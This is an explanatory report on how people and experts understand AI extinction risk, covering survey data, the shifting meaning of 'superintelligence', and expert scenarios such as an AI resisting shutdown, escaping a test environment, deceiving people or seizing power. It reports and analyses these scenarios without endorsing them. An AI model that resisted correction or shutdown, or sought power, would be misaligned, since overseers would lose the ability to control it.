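Experts use "superintelligence" to mean AI that surpasses the best humans in virtually every field. The term gained a second, official meaning in the United States when President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026. The order directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" on websites and in reports, letters and policy documents, but not in statutes or documents already issued. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the order's full text.

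Trump had complained a week earlier that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", MeriTalk reported. The order justifies the new name by citing the power of "today's frontier systems", meaning the most advanced AI. These systems have arguably outgrown a name from the 1950s, but the order doesn't reserve the new name for them. Section 3 defines "Super Intelligence" as existing law defines "artificial intelligence", so the term now also covers programs that flag suspicious card payments.

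Six days before Trump signed the order, two progressives in Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, proposed banning superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. "Superintelligence" therefore had at least three meanings in Washington that autumn.

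| Meaning of "superintelligence" | Does a card-fraud program count? | Does AI that equals people across many fields, but doesn't surpass them, count? |
|---|---|---|
| Usual expert meaning | No | No |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | No | Yes |
| Executive Order 14434 | Yes | Yes |

In the expert sense of "superintelligence", the sentence "Superintelligence could wipe out humanity" is a warning about machines that can outthink everyone. In the federal sense, it is about AI in general, including spam filters and software that recommends films. A listener who has the federal sense in mind may find the warning absurd, because the AI on their phone seems harmless. Another such listener may find it more frightening than the speaker intended, because it seems to mean that the dangerous machines already exist.

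Voters could misunderstand the proposed ban in the same way. The White House has used the new term for America.gov, a federal website where people can ask questions about public services. A voter who knows the word from there could reasonably think Sanders and Casar want to shut the website down. A court would use the bill's definition, but few voters will read it.

By December 2026 the federal government was using both "AI" and "Super Intelligence". Giella found that the State Department described Pax Silica, its programme to strengthen the AI supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then used "AI" four times later on the same page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects it listed under its Office of Science had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to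 keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for the most advanced language models, those at or near superintelligence.

The official meaning may change again. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition that reflects the capabilities of advanced systems. A narrower definition could bring the federal meaning closer to the expert one, but only Congress can change the statute. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order doesn't require the White House to publish the proposal. Trump has also announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, will make the new term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). If that happens, investors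 will also see the term used with its federal meaning in company reports.

Simon Coghlan, who lectures on digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, doubts that the public will adopt the new name, according to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*. Even if he is right, people may now understand "superintelligence" differently than they did in early 2026, so a change in their answers to the same poll question may not mean that their opinions have changed. Pollsters could avoid this problem by describing the machine, as AIMS did with "smarter than humans".

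### Alignment and AI safety

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the right goals, but experts differ on whose goals those are. Some definitions require a system to do what its makers or users intend, while *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* defines alignment as making AI reliably pursue human values and interests. An AI that faithfully helps a terrorist design a virus is aligned in the first sense but badly misaligned in the second. A speaker who promises that alignment will make AI safe may therefore mean only that it will prevent loss of control, not misuse.

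People in the FrameWorks pilot were asked to define AI but not alignment, so the results don't show how they understand "alignment." People usually talk about aligning wheels, or about countries or politicians being aligned with one another. A listener could therefore easily take "aligned AI" to mean AI with a particular political slant, or AI that agrees with its owner. Someone who hears that a company's model is "misaligned" may picture a biased chatbot when the speaker means a system that resists shutdown.

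"AI safety" has the opposite problem, because people think they already know what it means. Specialists use it for the research field that studies the risks AI systems pose, and in discussions of extinction it often means preventing catastrophe. A parent may take it to mean keeping a chatbot from harming a child, and an office worker may take it to mean protecting confidential data. All of these uses are legitimate, but people who mean different things by the term can appear to agree about a danger that only some of them have in mind.

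Poll questions about "guardrails" also don't show which risks respondents have in mind. In the Quinnipiac poll that the Hindustan Times cites, 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails for AI, but they could have given that answer out of concern about fraud, jobs or human survival.

### Existential risk and p(doom)

"Existential risk" is a technical term, but "existential" has a much looser meaning in ordinary use. A newspaper may call falling sales an existential threat to a shop, and people have existential crises about turning forty. Some listeners will therefore take "existential risk from AI" to mean a threat to their profession or sense of purpose. Others will take it to mean extinction, which is closer to the technical meaning, though it leaves out futures in which people survive but have no control over what happens to them.

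AIMS used plainer descriptions, and 48% of respondents shared the concern that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", while 52% were concerned that AI might bring about "the end of the human race". The similar figures suggest that people understood the two phrases in much the same way, but the comparison is rough because the first statement was about what is likely and the second about what is possible.

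In a clean test, researchers would randomly give each person one name for the danger, such as "existential risk", "extinction risk" or "catastrophic risk", then ask how worried they were and what they thought would happen. The second question is essential because a name could raise or lower concern by making people imagine a different event.

Zhang and Dafoe tested whether the name of the technology affects how Americans answer questions about it. They asked whether AI, "AI and robots" or "robots" needed careful management, varying the term at random, and found no clear difference in the answers. Overall, 82% agreed, so people may simply have wanted all three to be managed carefully. The name could still affect answers to more divisive questions.

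The term p(doom) uses the mathematical notation for probability, which can make a personal judgement look like a calculation. Listeners can also misunderstand what the number covers. Suppose a researcher gives a p(doom) of 20%, made up of a 5% chance of extinction and a 15% chance that people survive but permanently lose power. A listener who takes "doom" to mean that everyone dies will think the researcher puts the chance of extinction at 20%, four times the actual estimate. The listener also needs to know the time frame, since a 20% chance by 2030 is a much more urgent warning than a 20% chance by 2200.

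### Specialists also lack the vocabulary

Many people who build or study AI don't know the terms either. Field emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 111 took part, most of them academic researchers. He asked how well they knew four AI safety terms.

| Term | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
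| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to check and control AI as it becomes more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

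Of the experts, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and another 16% knew a little about it. The remaining 63% included people who had heard the term but knew nothing more, so the paper's abstract misstates the result when it says that only 21% "had heard of" the concept.

It is also normal for experts in a large field not to know some of its jargon. About 41% of the same experts had never heard of Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning, or had heard only the name. But instrumental convergence, unlike Markov random fields, is one of the main arguments for extinction risk. It explains why an AI might resist shutdown even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, since a machine that has been switched off can't achieve its goal. An expert who doesn't know this argument may reject the risk without having considered it.

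Experts who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 26 experts knew the term, so the 15% is roughly four people. Experts more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to be less likely to believe that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

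Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Scepticism could also be the reason some people do not know the research, because those who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from an AI safety fellowship, which they would be unlikely to have joined if they thought the danger was imaginary.

People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. In the same survey, 51% of experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. Since 63% knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, at least one expert in seven must have accepted its best-known prediction without knowing much about the theory. A member of the public who says "it can't finish the job if we switch it off, so it won't let us" has explained the core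 of instrumental convergence without using technical terms.

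## What people say when asked how AI could end humanity

Pollsters have hardly ever asked people how AI would cause human extinction. They have asked which events might cause extinction, what worries people about AI, and why people reject experts' warnings. The answers to these related questions offer partial explanations, but few fully explain how AI would kill everyone.

### Naming AI without a prompt

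Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans its open question about extinction. The share who named AI among their three answers rose from 7% in that first wave to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. Each wave has only about 300 participants, recruited through the online research platform Prolific. The rise from 12% to 15% could therefore easily be chance, but the rise from 7% to 24% is too large to be explained that way.

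The Observatory counts people as aware of the risk if AI or a similar term is among their three answers. "Robots" and "computers" count, but "technology" doesn't. This rule is easy to apply, but it ignores what people mean by the words they use. It includes someone who writes "robots" with only a film in mind and excludes someone who writes "technology" to mean misaligned superintelligence.

The Observatory calls the method rough. Some participants didn't take every question seriously, others contradicted themselves, and it doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful on its own. The Observatory also asked for a probability of extinction, and many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, "even if they didn't see the existential risk of AI at all". If that is right, some of the people who give pollsters a high probability aren't thinking of any way AI could cause extinction. But this is the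 Observatory's impression rather than a measured result, and it adds that the two methods usually showed similar trends.

Critics objected that someone may know the argument about AI but rank three other dangers higher. The Observatory accepted this but doubted that it made much difference, because few people have three other serious worries about extinction. A British survey suggests that it may matter more. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 adults for the three things most likely to lead to extinction in the next 100 years, and about 90% gave exactly three. People will name three dangers if a survey asks for three, even if they don't seriously worry about them, so they will include AI only if it ranks in the top three of those they think of.

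In Britain, people usually named other threats instead of AI. Elsey and Moss, who work for Rethink Priorities, weighted their results to match the adult population and estimated that 58% would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 25% cosmic events such as asteroid strikes. They estimated that 9% would name AI, about the same as natural disasters (10%). Voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI, perhaps only because they were much less likely to use an answer on climate change.

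The share of people who named AI in the open question was only about half the share who picked it from a list of causes in YouGov's earlier British poll. Climate change did better in the open question (58%) than on the list (38%), partly because most people gave three answers to the open question but picked only about two from the list. The extra answers should have raised AI's share too. Elsey and Moss suggest that the idea may not occur to people until they see it, or that it does occur to them but they keep quiet for fear of looking silly. People who didn't think of AI probably have no explanation of the danger ready, while those who kept quiet may have one.

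Open questions about extinction may also miss people who fear the misuse of AI, because they may name the direct cause of death instead of AI. Someone who expects terrorists to design a disease with AI's help might well write "man-made virus", which Elsey and Moss's coding scheme would put under man-made pandemics. The question is better at finding people who expect AI to kill us directly.

### What people fear when they talk about AI

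Surveys that ask open-ended questions about AI, without mentioning extinction, get more detailed answers, but most are about other harms. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* found that 57% of adults rated AI's risks for society as high. Pew asked them to give the main reason in their own words. Of this group, 27% said that AI erodes human abilities and connections, 18% mentioned damage to accurate information, 17% raised concerns about people's ability to control AI, and 11% mentioned crime and other malicious uses.

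The 17% amounts to about one adult in ten. Pew's category of control is broader than what experts mean by loss of control, such as machines that resist shutdown. Under this heading, Pew quotes a man in his sixties who wrote that society would be too slow to regulate AI and that the technology would outpace attempts to manage it.

Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, had 330 Americans write down their own fears before showing them anyone else's. Job loss came up 144 times, irresponsible use 66 times, AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times, over-reliance 20 times and AI gaining consciousness 19 times. Participants brought up job loss almost three times as often as uncontrollable AI, although the paper's summary says that the public fears AI getting out of control.

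People seem to have much the same priorities whether they speak or type their answers. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults answered questions aloud. Their most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss and misinformation. A few said, without being prompted, that even the people who build AI don't seem to be in control of it. That comes close to a reason for fearing loss of control, but it doesn't explain what would happen if the builders lost it.

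Catastrophe comes up more often in longer conversations. In April 2026, YouGov had an AI interviewer ask American adults what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. The interviewer asked each person up to 12 questions, with follow-ups based on their answers. Of the 1,184 participants, 20% raised long-term existential risk. They came back to it nearly six times each on average, and their comments on it were more negative than those on any of the other 12 themes. When YouGov did the same with 1,263 British adults, 26% raised safety and catastrophic risk.

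These participants chose to chat with an AI interviewer, so they aren't a representative sample of either country, and people who strongly dislike AI may well have stayed away. The themes are also broad. The American theme covers AI escaping human control, shifts in power, weaponisation and large-scale harm to societies, so the 20% is not the share who talked about extinction.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* found less concern among people who use the company's chatbot, Claude. An AI interviewer asked 80,508 users in 159 countries whether AI could develop in ways that went against their values, and 6.7% raised existential risk. Far more raised unreliability (26.7%) and jobs (22.3%). Concern about existential risk may have been lower partly because regular users presumably like AI more than most people do, and because the interviewer asked about their hopes first.

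### People or machines as the culprit

When people say who or what would do the damage, they tend to blame other people. The Quinnipiac University Poll found this, although 12% had no opinion and 2% said without being prompted that there would be no harm to humanity. In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) gave 51,993 Americans a list of 20 possible harms, and they flagged criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue". Studies that let people answer in their own words mostly found the same.

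| Study | Harm by people using AI | AI beyond human control |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, choice between the two | 52% | 33% |
| Moreira and colleagues, fears in people's own words | Irresponsible use, 66 mentions | AI uncontrollable, 49 mentions |
| Anthropic, interviews with Claude users | Malicious use, 13.0% | Existential risk, 6.7% |
| YouGov, interviews with British adults | Misuse and online harms, 32% | Safety and catastrophic risk, 26% |
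| Pew Research Center, main reason for rating risks high | Malicious uses, 11% | Ability to control AI, 17% |

Misuse is the leading answer except in Pew's survey, where the control category includes complaints about weak regulation. Misuse probably leads elsewhere because it is familiar. Anthropic points out that the most common fears on its list all have precedents in earlier technologies, and people already know about criminals. A machine with its own goals has no precedent outside fiction.

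The misuse figures don't show that most people expect misuse to cause extinction, because they include lesser harms such as scams. YouGov's British misuse theme covers fraud, scams and deepfakes, while weapons and military uses fall under catastrophic risk. Anthropic's category of malicious use ranges from scams to bioweapons. If researchers counted only the kinds of misuse that could kill everyone, misuse's lead over loss of control might shrink or disappear.

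### How far the pictures go

None of these studies counted how many causal steps people supplied. The published quotations give some idea, though researchers pick quotations that are vivid or typical. Most of the speakers were answering a question about AI in general, so it would be unfair to fault them for not explaining extinction. But their answers can show which causal links come to mind readily.

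People who worry about bad actors using AI usually explain only the first part of how misuse could lead to extinction. A man in Scotland told YouGov's interviewer that AI had the destructive potential of nuclear weapons and was too powerful for a wealthy few to own, but he didn't say what they would do with it. A man in north-west England expected greed, war and the collapse of society, and mentioned governments using AI in warfare and the manipulation of news and social media. His account is more complete, with culprits, methods and harm, but it ends in chaos that some people would survive.

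Accounts of fraud are much more complete. Another British participant explained that a criminal could imitate a child's voice to send a parent a false alarm. A listener can separately check whether the software can copy a voice, whether criminals have it, and whether a frightened parent would fall for the trick.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, shows the same contrast in one interview, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). His main concern was losing his job, and he described how it could happen, with self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 around the clock, loading and unloading. For the larger danger, he referred to the film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said he didn't know where AI would end up.

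People who imagine hostile machines in this way usually describe the outcome vividly without explaining the motive. Some suppose that the machine becomes conscious, as in the 19 mentions that Moreira and colleagues recorded. An expert would instead point to misaligned goals, as one of the Claude users, an American software engineer, did: "If you build superintelligence without solving alignment, then nobody gets to grow up." This account is much fuller than most because it includes capability, misalignment and death, but it doesn't explain how the machine would resist correction or what it would use to kill anyone.

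People who answer with a film title may also have more of an explanation in mind than the title conveys. In the *Terminator* series, a military AI attacks humanity with nuclear weapons after its operators try to switch it off. That plot covers the AI's capability, its resistance to shutdown and its means of attack, although some people survive. It is impossible to tell without asking whether someone who mentions the film remembers the plot or only the robots.

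Participants in American focus groups in the summer of 2026 also brought up films, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Hearing about an OpenAI model that had escaped its isolated test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception reminded them of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. But the script they listened to had referred to the "science fiction" and "Hollywood" nature of the risk, so they didn't think of films entirely on their own.

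People describe gradual dependence on AI in more detail than any other scenario, though it is the furthest from extinction. In Anthropic's survey of the American public, 56% worried that people would become unable to think for themselves. Among the Claude users, 21.9% raised a loss of human autonomy, which included AI making decisions without oversight and people becoming passive, and 16.3% raised the decline of thinking skills. A teacher told Pew that children need to struggle with problems to develop curiosity and critical thinking, and that AI was taking the struggle away. She explained how she thought AI caused the harm, so anyone who disagreed could dispute each step.

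The fear of depending on AI resembles the start of gradual disempowerment. But someone who worries that AI will make students lazy has explained only how people lose skills, not how they lose the power to take decisions back or how they die. Most of this worry is about the future. Only about a fifth of the Americans who feared dependence said they would be significantly disrupted if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who didn't fear it.

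Other people express alarm without picturing how AI would cause a disaster, or at least without describing it. To illustrate long-term existential risk, YouGov quotes an American man over 55 who thought AI would probably affect society more than the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet combined. He named no harm or cause. A Scottish participant compared safe AI to drinking water and unsafe AI to a tsunami heading for his house, "potentially apocalyptic". He made a sensible point about scale and control, but did not say what the disaster would consist of.

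The people quoted here most often leave out why an AI system would do something its makers didn't want. This may be because users don't see that part of the process. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans everyday scenarios involving a fictional chatbot, such as asking it for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. Participants widely recognised failures they could see in the chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of failures that began earlier, in how developers collected data and designed and released the system. The study wasn't about extinction, but misalignment also arises during development.

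### Why some people reject the danger

People who dismiss the risk sometimes say more about how AI would have to cause extinction than people who accept it. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction, and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the comments of the 342 who disagreed by reason, allowing a comment to count under more than one.

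| Reason | Share of the 342 who disagreed | Step it disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | None |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | The outcome, often with no reason |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | Capability, for now |
| AI will stay under our control | 8.8% | Misalignment or resistance |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | Usually none |
| AI isn't capable of harm, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% | Capability or motive |
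| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | None |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | Means to act |

These percentages are shares of the people who disagreed, not of the public. The 8.8% who said AI would stay under our control were about 30 people, fewer than 3% of everyone surveyed. Rethink Priorities also didn't weight the sample to match the population. In its earlier, weighted survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

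The most common reason for disagreeing with the statement was its comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This isn't really an objection to the causal story, since someone who thinks nuclear war deserves more attention may still believe that AI could kill everyone. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43.3% against 27.8%), and respondents often named climate change as a higher priority.

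People who said "not yet" also left out a step in their reasoning. One person couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably and concluded that the danger wasn't close. Another recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that people were still here 39 years later. Many seemed to think that if AI can't cause extinction today, nobody needs to worry about it today. That follows only if AI won't become capable of it soon, or if there will be time to respond when it does, and few said so. People who aren't afraid can be vague about causes too. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so this reason may now be less persuasive.

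At most about one in seven of those who disagreed said that AI would stay under control, lacked the capacity for harm or had no body. Their comments are the most useful for understanding how laypeople reason about the danger. One person, who admitted to not fully understanding AI, asked why nobody could just shut off the computer it runs on. Another didn't see why AI would want people extinct, or how it could achieve this without a body. These two people were asking about AI's motive, its means and how it would resist being shut off, which are the parts that worried people most often leave out of their accounts.

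People who agreed with the statement generally wrote less informative comments. Many just repeated that AI was risky and that people should take it seriously. Rethink Priorities didn't analyse these comments formally, so nobody knows how many contained a causal step. The survey asked people to explain their response to the statement, and "it's risky" is a reasonable answer to that. Rethink Priorities notes that people on both sides may have thought up some of their reasons afterwards to justify a gut reaction.

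### The question no representative survey seems to have asked

No representative survey appears to have asked people to explain, step by step, how AI could lead to extinction, so the share of the public who could do so fully, partly or not at all is unknown. The 9% and 24% figures don't measure this, because someone who gave a one-word answer may have had a whole argument in mind or only that word.

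Interviews would be a natural way to learn how people think AI could end humanity, because an interviewer can ask follow-up questions. Rethink Priorities called for such interviews in 2023, but the conversations since then have had other purposes. Engagious was testing campaign messages, so its script supplied the explanation and participants reacted to it. YouGov's interviewer could have asked people who raised existential risk how it would happen, but YouGov published only themes and a few quotations, with no count of the steps people described.

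A proper study could ask a representative sample how AI might lead to everyone's death, follow each answer with "and what would happen then?", and record which causal steps people gave. It would also need to ask the same about nuclear war and pandemics. Many people who name nuclear war would probably struggle to explain how it would kill everyone in countries that no bomb had hit. If accounts of these other threats were just as incomplete, the missing explanation would reflect how people think about extinction in general rather than anything specific to AI.

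## What experts answer when asked how it would happen

After a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, several outlets published articles in September and October 2026 about how this could happen. Some writers asked experts, and others asked a chatbot.

### The "but how?" articles

In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, the Chicago Sun-Times columnist Neil Steinberg describes one neighbour who was worried about AI and another who was storing freeze-dried food. He couldn't see what AI would do to them, so he asked Google's chatbot, Gemini. It listed four dangers: a machine with a badly chosen goal, a machine people can no longer switch off, people using AI to do harm, and people gradually handing decisions to systems nobody understands.

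Gemini explained the badly chosen goal with the paper clip example, in which the machine would protect itself, gather resources and then stop people from interfering. If people got in its way, it "neutralizes the obstacle". Steinberg responded, "Again, how?", which is fair, because Gemini had explained the motive and then used a euphemism for the killing. He found the slow surrender scarier, but like many people in the surveys, he replaced an unfamiliar danger with a familiar one, an insurance company whose software refuses to pay for removing a tumour.

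In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a columnist asks a chatbot much the same question and gets a fuller answer. In the chatbot's account, AI becomes much smarter than people, learns to improve itself without their help, and pursues a badly specified goal with as little regard for them as builders have for an ant hill. In one example, a machine told to stop all war seizes laboratories or weapons and ends humanity, because without people there would be no war. This answer covers almost every step of a causal account, but it doesn't explain why the attack would reach everyone.

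Scripps News asked experts how AI could cause human extinction, and they disagreed. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit, could easily imagine an AI tricking someone into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares suggested that an AI might use an automated laboratory without human help. He also worried about robots that can build power plants, factories and more robots, because people would eventually be unable to switch them off. But Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thought an engineered virus would more likely fail than work. Scripps News also noted that Elon Musk's humanoid robots have repeatedly missed their release dates.

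In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, ranks five scenarios from the vaguest to the most precise:

1. A superintelligence uses a method that people can't imagine.
2. It turns everything into paper clips.
3. It releases a new disease.
4. AI sets off a nuclear war.
5. People destroy their own society, with AI's help.

Walsh thinks the list also runs from the least to the most probable. In the scenario he considers most precise, society could break down after job losses, misinformation, broken politics and artificial companions, and gradually lose the ability to support human life. But he doesn't explain why no group of people anywhere would survive.

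Detail doesn't make a scenario more likely either, since a specific version of an event can't be more probable than the event itself. Walsh's ranking is consistent with this because none of his five scenarios contains another, but a reader could easily think a story is more probable because it is easier to picture.

The articles also differ on basic facts. Scripps News says nuclear weapons are generally understood to be capable of killing all human life, while Walsh estimates that today's stockpiles could kill perhaps half of humanity, mostly through famine. They also draw different lessons from Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that someone had to carry the worm in on a USB drive, so an AI on the internet would struggle to reach nuclear controls.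 Walsh cites it as evidence that disconnecting a system from the internet doesn't make it safe. Both points are reasonable, but neither settles whether an AI could start a nuclear war.

### Who, if anyone, intends the killing

The most systematic answer came a year earlier in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), written to answer people who hear the warnings and ask "But how?". Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at Berkeley and Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician in Toronto. They sort every possible mass killing involving AI by who intends it, which can be states, institutions such as companies, individuals, AI itself or no one. A case that fits several categories goes in the earliest one in the table below, so the AI category contains only killings that no human intended.

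They tell one story for each category.

| Who intends to kill | What happens | How the story ends |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights, outnumber people as workers, consumers and voters, and use farmland for their own needs | Most of the remaining people starve or die of other side effects |
| States | Drone armies respond automatically to every breach of a border, and a war escalates beyond leaders' control | Almost all humans die |
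| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one of them releases a disease | Most humans die |
| Individuals | People who want humanity dead rehearse an attack in simulated worlds | Most or all humans die |
| AI | AI systems seize power and build an economy that doesn't need people | The machines use living things, including people, as raw material |

In three of the five categories, humans intend the harm, and most of the public also attributes the intent to humans. The story in which nobody intends any harm is the least like a film. It is also the hardest to classify as either misuse or loss of control, the usual division, because no one attacks humanity and no machine escapes. People lose their jobs, then their votes, then their food, and each change looks like progress to somebody. This resembles gradual disempowerment, except that it continues until people die.

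Critch and Tsimerman's categories cover every case by definition, since any killing is either intended or not. The scheme is therefore no evidence that a killing in any category is likely, and they attach no probabilities to their stories. The categories are useful because each calls for different precautions. A treaty on automated weapons might prevent the drone war, for instance, but it wouldn't stop robots from taking over farmland.

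A bigger problem, shown in the table's last column, is that only the story about AI's own intent clearly ends with everyone dead. Critch and Tsimerman define omnicide as the killing of "all or almost all" humans, and their other stories allow for survivors. So even a paper written to explain how AI could kill everyone mostly doesn't explain how the last survivors would die.

The story about individuals also leaves out the method. In it, the attackers practise until they have solved every problem, then carry out the plan. Nobody should publish workable instructions for mass murder, but without them readers can't fully check the claim, and expert accounts of misuse probably look weaker than they are.

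### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Other experts argue that they don't need to describe a path to extinction. The best-known are Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with him. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to the book, they compare humanity to someone playing chess against the program Stockfish. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, but the player can't predict its moves, because that would require being as good at chess as Stockfish.

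Chess ratings make this precise. The Elo system gives each player a number based on past results. If one player's rating is *d* points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players have *d* = 0 and expect half a point each. With a gap of 400 points, the weaker player expects 1/11, or about 0.09. With a gap of 800, the exponent is 2, so E = 1 / (1 + 100), or about 0.01. Over 101 games, the weaker player should score about one point, perhaps from two draws and 99 losses. A person who doesn't know how a knight moves could make this forecast from the two ratings, though even a grandmaster couldn't list the moves of one of the games in advance.

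In chess, the gap between people and machines is already about this large. When Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, had a rating of 2853, the program Stockfish had an estimated rating of 3549. That 696-point difference gives Carlsen an expected score of about 0.018 per game, or one point every 56 games. This figure is rough because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing one another.

Yudkowsky had made the same argument years earlier, that people can and often do know the outcome of a process without knowing the steps. In *Belief in Intelligence*, from Read the Sequences, he imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He confidently expects to arrive, even though he can't predict a single turn.

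But Yudkowsky also notes that these predictions depend on knowing the person's goal. He can predict where the car will end up because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, and he can predict the result of a chess game because he knows that each player wants to checkmate the other. Skill alone lets an observer predict only that the driver or player will get what they want. If the friend secretly wanted to go to the beach, great skill at driving would take them there instead of to the airport.

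The chess analogy therefore supports only half of the argument for extinction. It makes it plausible that a far more capable AI would get its way in a conflict with people, but it doesn't show that a conflict would happen or that everyone would die if the AI won. Soares supports the other half with the argument about competition for resources. He told Scripps News that AI systems that could use more computers and didn't care about people would by default make the world unliveable. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of the book's supplement, also treats this as the most likely outcome, but explains that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty.

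Together, the two halves form a causal account that includes capability, misaligned goals and, unlike most of the stories in the taxonomy, a reason why nobody would be left. It deliberately leaves out how the AI would get the physical means to kill everyone. Soares told Scripps News that he is less worried about an AI taking existing nuclear weapons than about one that could start with almost nothing and make its own, or something more advanced.

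### Where the chess analogy breaks down

Chess has fixed rules, and a forecast based on an Elo gap draws on millions of past games. The world has no complete set of rules, and no AI has ever competed with humanity for control of it. Nobody can put a number on *d*, so the formula illustrates the argument but can't supply the probability that people would lose. Anyone who trusts the forecast of extinction has to rely on the analogy itself.

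In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee points out other differences between chess and a conflict with AI. Both chess players see the whole board, and a program can look many moves ahead because the rules are simple. Generals and scientists often lack these advantages, so they have to learn from experience, which takes time however clever they are. Chess players also start with equal forces, while a rogue AI would start out far weaker than governments and large companies. Lee notes that the scientists who built the atomic bomb were cleverer than the politicians they worked for, but the politicians stayed in charge.

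Unequal forces matter a great deal in chess too. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that the chess program AlphaZero was superhuman only when both sides started equal, and puts the value of a pawn at about 200 Elo points. At that rate, a program 700 points ahead of the best human could give up two pawns and still be 300 points ahead. If it gave up its queen, usually valued at nine pawns, it would fall 1,100 points behind and lose almost every game. The conversion is crude, especially for large handicaps, but it shows that superior skill can make up for a small disadvantage but not a huge one. We can't learn from chess whether humanity's armies, factories and power stations are worth two pawns or a queen.

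People who expect AI to win have an answer to this. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, by Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, argues that AI systems wouldn't need to be superintelligent to win. Even human-level AI could quickly rival human civilisation in population and resources, because people can copy software. On this view, the machines' material disadvantage would be temporary. But they would have to acquire resources without people noticing or objecting, so this reply depends on the kind of steps that the chess analogy was meant to make unnecessary.

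Lee also observes that anyone can avoid losing badly to a chess program by running a second copy and playing the moves it recommends. He expects people to use other AI systems to defend themselves against a rogue AI in the same way. This defence works only if those systems help people, so it may not be much use if the same training methods have given all of them goals that people didn't intend. Lee thinks developers will probably be able to give copies of the leading models different goals, as they can with today's models.

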